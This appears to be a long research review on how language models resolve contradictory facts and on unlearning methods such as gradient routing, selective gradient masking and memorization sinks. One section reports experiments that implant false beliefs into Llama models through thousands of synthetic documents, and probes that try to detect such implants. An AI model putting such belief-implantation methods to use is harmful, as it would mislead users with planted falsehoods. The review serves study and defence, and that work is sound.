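In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found a related effect when the model had less information. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a Pythia model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

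In a second stage, the model was trained only on new definitions, with no answers to check them against. When it later answered questions, it used definitions with the reliable tag more often, although it had learned to predict both kinds equally well. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it increased with model size. However, when the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, which does not fit a simple account of learned reliability.

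### Frequency and order

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models prompts containing contradictory documents. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim was enough to reverse this preference. These conflicts were all in the prompt, not in the weights. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when a prompt contradicted what a model had memorised, models tended to keep the memorised answer more often if the subject was common, though the strength of the effect varied between models.

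A true claim has little advantage over a false one that is equally frequent and equally well presented. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. The largest of the main models had 86 million weights. When the errors were random, it gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it divided between that solution and every possible error. When a consistent false rule produced the errors, the correct solution received 49%, which indicates no preference. Correct solutions did have some advantage over one false rule of a different design.

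The usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, gave a score of 87% for the same random errors. This exaggerates the preference for the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten possible errors a probability of 0.05. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Li and colleagues also compared pairs of answers, but each of their sources had only one version of a fact, so their scores avoid this problem.

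The order of training matters too, though the evidence comes from facts that do not contradict one another. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model 20 invented facts in sequence. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model could answer 1% of questions about the earlier facts after the full sequence. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%. Further tests showed that the difference came from how the later facts were worded. An early fact survived in 44 to 48% of cases when varied examples of other facts followed it, and in 8 to 9% when repeated statements did. How they taught the early fact itself had no clear effect.

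A model's activations also carry information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six batches of facts, one after another. A simple classifier trained on the activations could distinguish subjects in the first batch from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy. After the model had trained for 30 more passes on all the batches mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could in principle use this signal to prefer the more recent of two claims. The experiment did not include contradictory claims, so it does not show whether models do this.

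### Facts implanted against existing knowledge

Contradictions become more lopsided when a model already knows a fact from pretraining and then trains on texts that deny it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

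The models adopted most of the implanted claims. A model trained to state that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the higher temperature when writing code for an oven. Models kept most claims even when the researchers told them that their training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the claims. Obvious falsehoods were less robust. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Prompts that asserted the false claims could also change a model's answers, but these changes often disappeared when the answers were challenged.

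The old knowledge sometimes remained. While reasoning about cakes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F. This is an intra-memory conflict in which the model usually follows the new claim. Counterfactual tuning could create the same kind of conflict.

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with both true and false implants, still identified most of the false implants. It failed on the most plausible claims, which were those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five sets about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, it may have detected something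 other than disbelief, such as the generated documents' frequent use of words that express surprise.

The probability the model assigned to a claim beforehand explained about 60% of the variation in implant success between claims on most measures. The number of documents also mattered, and false answers typically began to dominate after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered, since replacing fictional experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, had no clear effect.

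That result seems to conflict with the preference for formal texts, but the experiments differ in scale. Li and colleagues used five texts for each side of a contradiction, while Slocum and colleagues trained on thousands of documents that all agreed. With that much repetition, a small advantage from a source's reputation may no longer show.

### Removing one of two contradictory facts

If separate pathways retrieve the two facts about Cavalli, an unlearning method should be able to weaken one and leave the other intact. It could remove the link to the University of Ohfgrgr, and the model would then answer "Ukopnwm" more reliably. The silencing results are the closest evidence for this. For invented people, when the exclusive heads behind one answer were silenced, the model switched to the other answer in 67 to 99% of cases. The rate for real subjects was only 20 to 51%, which suggests that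 removing one of two contradictory facts about a real person would be harder.

Pham and colleagues' interventions lasted for one question and left the weights unchanged, so they did not remove any facts. The researchers chose a new set of heads for each question and did not report whether silencing a head changed answers about other people. It might well have, because SynWikiBio has only 25 universities for 2,000 people, or about 80 people per university. A head that seems exclusive to Cavalli's link with Ohfgrgr may help to produce that name for everyone who studied there.

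Separating the updates for different facts does not necessarily protect those facts from one another either. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that made the weight changes for successive facts overlap less. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 47% with the penalty and 44% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit. But the overlap was already low without the penalty, so there was little to reduce.

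SynWikiBio could be used to test unlearning directly. If the forget set consists of the 1,000 contradicting biographies, the clean model can serve as the retrained model. In GPT-2 XL, the answer from the remaining biography has an average probability of 0.43 in the conflicted version and 0.66 in the clean one. Successful unlearning should therefore raise that probability to about 0.66 and make the contradicting answer less likely, while leaving answers about the other people unchanged. A method that suppressed both universities as answers would fail this test, even though it had removed the unwanted one.

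## Forgetting biology in models that keep it more or less separate

Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a model can lose a fact more cleanly if it keeps that fact separate from others. But their invented people and real subjects differed in many other ways too. A proper test needs models that have read the same text and differ only in how entangled their knowledge is. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on Wikipedia, made some of them handle biology more separately than others, and applied the same unlearning methods to all six. Earlier studies had kept the model fixed and changed the forget set or the method, so something other than entanglement could have explained their results.

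### Choosing which weights a text can change

When a model trains on a passage, it first predicts each token from the tokens before it (the forward pass). The training program then calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the loss (the backward pass). Normally each passage changes nearly all the weights a little, so weights that encode biology also encode history and sport.

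Gradient routing controls which weights each passage can change during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient on each connection by a number α, which the experimenter can set differently for each passage. If α is 1 everywhere, training is normal. If α is 0 on a connection, no gradient flows back through it, so the passage cannot change weights that its gradient could reach only through that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

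Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking (SGTM), a variant that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed in *Beyond Data Filtering*. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then sets the gradients of protected weights to zero just before the update. This disturbs training less than blocking a connection, which also alters the gradients of weights further back.

Both groups trained models with 254 million weights in 16 layers. In each layer, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the MLP (the intermediate values it computes) for biology. Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier identified the biology articles, which contain about 3.7% of the tokens. SGTM then treats each passage in one of three ways.

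| Passage | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Normal | Gradients of all unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| A random 10% of other text | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |
| The remaining 90% of other text | Normal | Normal | All |

Training on labelled biology text therefore doesn't change the unreserved weights, although the model still uses them to process the text. The random 10% trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does little harm to performance on other subjects.

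### Why unlabelled biology ends up in the same place

A classifier that gives each article one topic will miss some biology. For example, an article on medicine may explain how cells divide, and SGTM lets training on that article change any weight. Yet much of what the model learns from such passages ends up in the weights reserved for biology. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

To demonstrate this with a single word, they trained a model with 303 million weights and restricted what it learned from predicting "California" to one coordinate of the vectors passed between its middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction had applied only to "California".

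Absorption probably reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights have learned from labelled biology, they respond to similar text and help predict it. An unlabelled biology passage then produces large gradients in them, and the better they predict the passage, the less error remains for other weights to correct.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a smaller model, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with weights reserved for Spanish. They switched off the masking and measured the size of the gradients relative to the weights. As expected, Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than elsewhere. The unreserved weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Gradient size therefore doesn't fully explain how the model kept Spanish separate, and the direction of the updates may also matter.

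They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the unreserved weights. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as the model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

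### Deleting the reserved weights

Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM to remove knowledge by deleting weights. After training on Wikipedia, they set the reserved weights to zero and compared the resulting model with two models trained on filtered text. A weak filter removed biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach each one.

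After deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology about as well as an ordinary model trained with 99% less compute. For the filtered models, the figures were 95% and 96%. On the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model's penalty was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. The paper gives its penalty on general subjects as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models improved on general subjects because they used the compute saved by filtering to train on additional general text.

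The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore. When Shilov and colleagues trained the models on biology again, the SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 13 million.

SGTM requires labels before training, so it cannot handle a later request to erase something that nobody had set apart. But it tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. In the bilingual experiments, filtering matched SGTM's forgetting only when the classifier caught every Spanish story. SGTM usually had a higher loss on English, however.

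Strict separation also makes the reserved subject harder to learn. Before deletion, the fully masked model's penalty on biology was already 85%, probably because so few weights could learn from labelled articles. Looser masking with more reserved units reduced this to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was only 88%, so the model retained more biology.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related design at larger scales. They added a small removable MLP to each layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. At every size, removing a subject's modules gave results close to those of a model trained without that subject. One training run could replace five separate runs on filtered data. These results show that routing can separate subjects in models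 much larger than those of Wybitul and colleagues. However, the experiment removed knowledge by switching off modules and did not test whether separation makes ordinary unlearning easier.

### Six models and three measures of entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM only to vary entanglement. They then applied unlearning methods that received no information about which weights were reserved, rather than deleting those weights.

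The six models used SGTM for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of their training steps. The masked steps always came last, so the 40% model trained normally for the first 60% of its steps. Spreading the masked steps randomly through training would have made the models differ less in how separate biology was, because absorption would have separated it substantially even at low percentages.

To measure entanglement, the researchers fed the models test passages from two subjects at a time. For each passage, they averaged the final layer's vectors over all tokens and scaled the average to length 1. This turned each subject into a cloud of points, one per passage, and they compared the two clouds in three ways.

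The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the separation between clouds. It falls as the subjects become more separate.

The maximum mean discrepancy compares similarities between points:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are passages on one subject, y and y′ are passages on the other, and k is a similarity that is high for nearby points and approaches zero for distant ones. If the clouds coincide, the three averages cancel. If they are far apart, the last average is small and the measure is high.

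To compute the sliced Wasserstein distance, the researchers projected both clouds onto a random line, paired their points in order and averaged the squared gaps. If three biology passages fall at 1, 2 and 3 and three history passages at 5, 6 and 7, every gap is 4 and the average squared gap is 16. The researchers repeated this for 512 random lines and averaged the results.

By all three measures, more masking separated biology further from other subjects. The largest change came between the 40% and 60% models, dividing the six models into a less separated group and a more separated one. Biology also moved away from medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, about two thirds as much as it did from the other subjects. As a control, the researchers compared these neighbouring subjects with the rest of Wikipedia, since SGTM had not deliberately separated the two. They also moved apart, but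 only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the rest did. Absorption of unlabelled biology in the neighbouring articles may explain this.

These measures capture how distinct the subjects' representations are in the model's final layer. They do not show whether the model uses different weights to process each subject, because two subjects could form distant clusters even if the model processed them with mostly the same weights.

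### Damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology with three methods, which were weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text while training on retained text. It multiplies each biology token's loss by the token's probability raised to the power 0.1, so the loss on a token with a probability of 0.01 is multiplied by 0.63. Weight divergence regularization also trains on retained text, but it uses no biology text and instead pushes the weights as far as possible from their starting values.

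A gentle setting may damage other subjects less only because it removes less biology, so the researchers tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs of each. For each rise in loss on biology, they found the lowest rise in loss on retained text. They compared the models where loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67).

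The table compares the most separated models, those with at least 60% masking, with the model that had none.

| Method | Rise in loss on other subjects | Rise in loss on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower, but errors overlap | Same order, but errors overlap |

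The clearest evidence comes from weighted gradient ascent, which split the models into the same two groups as the entanglement measures did. The neighbouring subjects were a harder test because none of the methods trained on them to preserve the models' knowledge of them.

With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones, even though the measures placed it in the less separated group. RMU also did very little damage to retained text, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization. Switching from that method to RMU would therefore have protected the text far more than separating the subjects did. But a method that does little damage doesn't necessarily remove knowledge thoroughly. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the model quickly recovered what RMU had removed.

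Each level of masking had only one trained model. The five runs show how much the results of unlearning vary when it starts from the same model, but not how much two models trained with the same masking would differ. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain the exception at 20%.

### What else the masking may have changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. It may also have changed how well the models knew biology before unlearning. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, full masking made a model much worse at biology even before deletion. Wybitul and colleagues measured each rise in loss from the model's own starting point, so a rise of 0.4 may mean that the most separated models lost a larger share of what they knew. It is unclear whether knowing less would have helped these models. In *Confess What You Know*, trying to unlearn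 facts that a model had never learned caused more damage than unlearning memorised ones.

SGTM also concentrates biology in a few weights, which could itself make unlearning easier. Masking came at the end of training, so in the most heavily masked models the unreserved weights had gone longest without labelled biology. Any biology those weights had learned earlier may have been fading before unlearning began.

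The amount of training is also uncertain. The paper describes a dataset of 3.7 billion tokens, but the listed settings (9,689 steps of 16 blocks, with 1,024 tokens per block) cover only 159 million. Shilov and colleagues used 512 blocks per step, so 16 may be the number per processor. If 16 is the total, these models had very little training for their size.

Even if entanglement caused the whole difference, the experiment tested only the separation of an entire subject from the rest of Wikipedia. Articles on biology and history use different words, which makes them easy to label and probably easier to separate. Rival facts, such as two composers credited with music for works called *The Salt Road* or two universities in one person's biographies, share nearly all their context. The results from these small models show that separating subjects can help, but not whether training could separate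 rival facts in the same way.

### Does it help to know where knowledge lies?

Many unlearning methods rely on localization, which means finding the weights or components that hold a piece of knowledge. They update only those parts in the hope of protecting everything else.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this on TOFU's invented authors with two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. An MLP produces its output by adding together value vectors in varying amounts. Three existing methods each selected the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant to the forget set. Updating a random 10% instead gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention in both models.

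Those methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues created a case where they knew the right ones:

1. Train the whole model on the retain set.
2. Pick a random 10% of the value vectors and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by updating either those vectors or a different random 10%.

Knowing the right vectors made no clear difference. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off, none of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. With five runs per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. But on the 0-to-1 measure that tracks the trade-off throughout unlearning, the average gap was never more than 0.018.

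In this experiment, the researchers knew where the new facts were, but pretraining and the retain set had already shaped the same value vectors. Restricting updates to those vectors protected the weights outside them, but not the other knowledge they contained.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found that location can affect whether forgotten information returns. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of most of the network's weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the two sets of details changed different weights. Ordinary text could still change all of these weights.

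The researchers then checked whether unlearning methods changed the weights assigned to the forget set. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from this group shows stronger signs of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, made the 1-billion-weight model forget email addresses well but scored only 0.515. A method restricted to the assigned weights scored 0.915, as expected from its design.

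To test whether the forgotten details would return, they trained the models on other people's personal details and then asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone and driver's licence numbers. The two methods also minimize different losses, so the choice of which weights to change may not fully explain the difference for email addresses. A fairer comparison would apply the same loss to an equal number of random weights, as Lee and colleagues did.

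The results are compatible because Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off during unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested what returned after further training. Changing weights elsewhere may suppress an answer without removing the information used to produce it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) had already argued, in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, that how well unlearning works depends on which components are changed. In their account, some MLP layers look up facts about a subject, and later components extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that trace which components affect the output tend to find the later ones, and changing those can leave the fact available to other prompts.

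They trained three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, a form of counterfactual tuning. The models chose the false sport on multiple-choice questions far more often when the training changed only the lookup layers than when it changed other components. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts when the edit had targeted lookup layers, but up to 63% when it had targeted components found by output tracing.

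The retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks, because in the others the models recovered either too easily or hardly at all. Still, Guo and colleagues' results need not conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who drew both of their regions from the whole network and so probably included lookup layers in each. Updating the wrong vectors may work as well as updating the right ones, as long as they are in the layers that handle the right stage of recall.

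### A known location can still be shared

Knowing where a fact lies and having it lie apart from other facts are different things. The difference is easiest to see in a single small step of gradient ascent. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient on retained text. The damage per unit of forgetting is approximately:

rise in retained loss / rise in forget loss = (g_f · g_r) / (g_f · g_f)

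Suppose a model has two weights and the unwanted fact depends only on the first, so g_f = (2, 0). If retained text depends only on the second weight, with g_r = (0, 3), the ratio is 0 and the step does no damage, even if nobody knows where the fact is. If retained text also depends on the first weight, with g_r = (1, 3), the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Locating the fact and updating only the first weight would still give 0.5.

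Wybitul and colleagues changed how separate the knowledge was without giving the unlearning methods its location. Lee and colleagues provided the location but did not isolate the knowledge there. The results are therefore consistent, even though separation helped in the first experiment and localization did not help in the second.

In ordinary models, unwanted knowledge is often stored in the same place as knowledge the model should keep. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extracted one circuit for a forget set and another for a task the model should keep. They wrote both circuits as logical formulas and used a solver to decide which neurons to change and which to preserve. When no choice could both disable the forget circuit and preserve the other, the solver identified the neurons responsible as conflicts.

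For questions about cyberattacks, only 4 to 16% of neurons belonged to the forget set alone and 32 to 44% were in conflict, depending on the task to be kept. CLUE trains the forget-only neurons to forget and the conflict neurons to balance forgetting with keeping the other task. When that task was sentiment classification, accuracy on the cyberattack questions fell from 55.5 to 26.7%. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 73 to 91%, because the method also trained on that task. But average accuracy on a range of other tasks fell from 62 to 39%, so finding the conflicts did not prevent severe damage to other abilities.

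*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats a fact's location as one piece of evidence for choosing which weights to update, and lets that choice change during unlearning.

Storing facts in different weights may not separate them enough for unlearning. In early tests for LACUNA, some methods unlearned poorly when the forget and retain sets contained questions about the same kind of detail, such as an email address, even though the details belonged to different people and training on them had changed different weights. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used different kinds of detail in the two sets. Questions about the same kind of detail probably rely on shared processing even when the answers are stored separately. Two contradictory answers about one person would be even harder to separate, because the same question retrieves both.

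## Frequent and rare facts as targets of forgetting

Training strengthens a fact each time it appears, which is how frequent facts overshadow rare ones. If repetition also ties a fact more closely to the model's general abilities, the facts that overshadow others would be the hardest to remove.

### Why repeated text is hard to cut out

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, looked for such ties in a model with about 344 million weights. They trained it on 20,000 children's stories that each appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. In a second version of the data, they added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons (hidden units in the MLPs) most responsible for the repeated text, and switched those neurons off.

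Removing ordinary stories damaged the model's predictions of other stories more than removing random strings. One of the methods worked very well on random strings but poorly on stories. A random string has little in common with other text, whereas a model can memorise a story by building on what it has already learned about stories and English.

Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that training does not keep the memorised text separate. Gradient descent in such a network finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose memorising a text requires a change of size 4. Putting it all in one new direction adds 4² = 16 to the sum, but spreading it over four directions adds only about 4 × 1² = 4 if the existing weights in those directions are small.

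The researchers first tried to force a separation with a form of gradient routing. Repeated stories could change only reserved neurons, and other stories could change only the rest. The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary one, probably because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the reserved neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on their output. (SGTM guards against this by training on some text with the reserved weights set to zero.)

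### Memorization sinks

Their own method keeps 70% of the MLP neurons active for every text. The other 30% form a pool of "memorization sinks", and each text activates about 30% of that pool. The text's identifier determines which sinks these are, so the same ones activate whenever the text reappears. Each layer's pool has only about 1,200 neurons for more than 20,000 texts, so about 6,000 texts share each sink, and only the combination of sinks is particular to one text.

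Memorised wording collects in the sinks because other texts overwrite it more slowly there. In a simplified version of the researchers' analysis, the score of a memorised token is roughly:

in shared neurons: a·k − b·(N − k)

in sinks: a·k − p·b·(N − k)

Here N is the total number of training steps, k is the number on the repeated text, and p is the share of other texts that activate the same sink. The positive constants a and b set how fast the model learns and forgets. With p = 0.3, the sinks forget only 30% as fast. As with absorption in SGTM, little error then remains for the shared neurons to learn from. Many texts reinforce general patterns, so these patterns still build up in the shared neurons.

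With its sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one that had never seen the repeated stories. The ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. The model with its sinks off had about two thirds the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly general text with some repeated stories. After ordinary training, the loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the loss on new stories was at most slightly higher than after ordinary training.

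The method depends on identifying repetitions. It still worked when 10% of them had the wrong identifier, but much less well when half did. In the larger models, the identifier is a number computed from a document's exact tokens, so two documents that state the same fact in different words activate different sinks. The fact itself should then end up in the shared neurons. Memorization sinks can therefore weaken the memory of a text repeated 100 times, but probably not of a fact stated in 100 different texts.

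A larger experiment supports this distinction. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article activated 100 of the sinks. To unlearn an article, they activated the most similar article's sinks in place of its own. They measured the truth ratio, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, adjusted for length.

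The truth ratio mostly fell towards zero for facts found in only one article. It held for facts found in several articles, though the similar article's sinks may have supplied some of these. Some facts from a single article also survived, but a model retrained without the article could predict those too. When the researchers instead applied gradient ascent or NPO to an article, the model lost facts in similar articles about as fast as the article's own.

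In a model built this way, a rare fact is easier to remove than a common one. Switching off one article's sinks removes what only that article states. If 100 articles state a fact, it would probably survive switching off the sinks of all 100, because the shared neurons would also store it. The experiment did not test this.

### Frequent facts in ordinary models

Most models have no sinks, so developers have to change the weights after training to remove a fact. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether frequent facts are harder to remove. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million weights, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. A sixth of the people had ten times as many biographies as the others. The models were also trained on questions and answers on half of the people, and learned to answer about 80% of the questions on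 the other half.

The researchers then made the models unlearn answers about either the frequent group or an equally large rare group. In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on questions about employers to below 20% for both groups, so the groups would have seemed equally forgotten if the researchers had only asked questions. But when given the start of a biography to complete, the model was about 20 percentage points more accurate for the frequent group. After refusal training, it completed at least 98% of the biographies correctly in both groups. With gradient ascent, larger models could still complete more of the biographies even as they stopped answering the questions.

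The biographies of the frequent group also had more varied wording, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of repetitions or the varied wording protected the facts.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B for real facts, such as countries' capitals and who wrote which book. They counted how often the two names in each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training data, and compared groups whose median counts differed at least 100-fold. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot less about the frequent facts than the rare ones. Even where it stopped answering questions about the frequent facts, its score on a true-or-false test of them stayed at or above 99%.

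Famous facts also usually have more connections to other knowledge than obscure ones do, and *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) argues that prompts about connected knowledge can reactivate information that a model seems to have forgotten. How easily a model forgets a fact also depends on the stage of training at which it learned it. In models that process both images and text, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed much faster under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. Experiments that teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, may therefore make forgetting look easier than it is.

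### Forget sets that do not match the model's knowledge

People who want a model to forget their personal details cannot see which details it has learned, so what they ask it to forget may not match what it learned. *Confess What You Know* calls this mismatch forget-set misalignment. To study it, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on ten question-answer pairs about each of 20 TOFU authors and held back five more pairs per author. One forget set contained five of the ten learned pairs per author, and a second also included the five held-back pairs. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

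| Facts tested | Before | Forget set of learned facts | Forget set with unseen facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned, same authors, left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

The first failure, "under unlearning", occurs when a forget set omits something the model knows. When a model was trained to forget half of what it knew about an author, it forgot the other half only about as much as it forgot facts about other authors.

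The second, "out-of-knowledge unlearning", occurs when a forget set includes something the model does not know. Adding unseen facts to the forget set hardly increased forgetting of the requested facts but did much more damage to the model's other knowledge. After 36 steps, the requested facts had a probability of 0.44 without the unseen facts and 0.41 with them. For facts about other invented authors, adding the unseen facts lowered the probability from 0.75 to 0.49.

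The paper explains both failures with the product of gradients introduced earlier, which estimates how much a small step of gradient ascent on one set of facts raises the loss on another. To explain under unlearning, the researchers subtracted the estimate for the retain set from that for the omitted facts. The difference stayed near zero, so unlearning damaged the omitted facts only about as much as it damaged the retain set.

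In the second forget set, half the facts are unseen, so its gradient, g_F, is the average of two parts:

g_F = ½ · g_learned + ½ · g_unseen

Throughout unlearning, the product of g_unseen with the retain set's gradient was far larger than that of g_learned. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a specific memory to weaken, but the size of the gradients probably also contributes. The gradient on a correct token's raw score is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Since 1 − p is 0.005 for a learned answer with p = 0.995 and 0.95 for an unseen answer with p = 0.05, the gradient is 190 times as large for the unseen answer.

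Forget sets built without access to the training data can contain many facts the target model was never trained on. When the researchers built one for TOFU from a language model's free recall, 91% of its facts were not among those the target model had been taught, and unlearning raised the loss on retained facts by 3.53. With RWKU's procedure, the share of untaught facts was 68% and the loss on retained facts rose by 0.31.

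Their own procedure, CONFS, reduced these figures to 54% and 0.11. It prompts the target model for facts about a person, asks follow-up questions, samples several answers to each question, and discards facts that do not appear consistently across the answers.

### How an overshadowed fact escapes a forget set

That consistency check could exclude an overshadowed fact from the forget set. Suppose a model is asked who wrote the music for the stage version of *The Salt Road*, and the correct answer, Ilse Maren, is overshadowed, so the model keeps answering "Tomas Verl". CONFS counts any stable answer as memorised, even a false one, so it could add the claim about Verl to the forget set and leave out the fact about Maren.

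If Maren had asked to have her link to the play removed, the model would pass a test that asks about the play, even before any unlearning. The link would remain in the weights, and the results on under-unlearning suggest that forgetting other facts about her would not remove it. A decoding method such as CoDA might recover it. Asking about Maren instead of the play could also reveal the link, because the film would compete less, but models cannot always recall a fact in both directions.

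A better test would compare the probability the model gives Maren's name with the probabilities it gives the names of equally plausible composers. If Maren's is consistently higher, the model has probably learned something about her, even if Verl's name comes first. The comparison should exclude Verl's name, because its high probability would hide the difference.

### Removing a dominant fact: a thought experiment

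Suppose a training corpus contains 100 statements that Verl wrote the film's music and one that Maren wrote the play's music. The model has been trained on the corpus enough times to store both facts, but it answers "Verl" whether it is asked who wrote the music for the film or for the play.

A developer could retrain the model without the 100 statements. Nothing in the training data would then connect Verl with either work, so that error would disappear. The new model would probably name Maren as the play's composer, because the statement about her would appear as often as before, without the competing statements about Verl. The closest measurements come from the controlled overshadowing experiments, where R was lower in models trained on fewer frequent statements per rare one.

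The retrained model might then make the opposite mistake and credit Maren with the film's music, since hers would be the only name paired with that title in its training data. Retraining does not guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it lacks the information. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gives an example in which a model retrained without the data on a fictional TOFU author answered a question about the author's books with a new title, "The Drowned Cathedral".

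The outcome of gradient ascent on the 100 statements is less certain. It lowers Verl's score for the film and probably for the play too, because the questions share most of their words. Whether Maren's name emerges depends on what happens to her score. In the invented example below, the update divides Verl's weight in the answer by 16 before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. In the last column, it also divides Maren's weight by 10.

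| Answer to the question about the play | Before | Only Verl's score falls | Maren's score falls too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Verl | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Ilse Maren | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| All other names | 10% | 40% | 63% |

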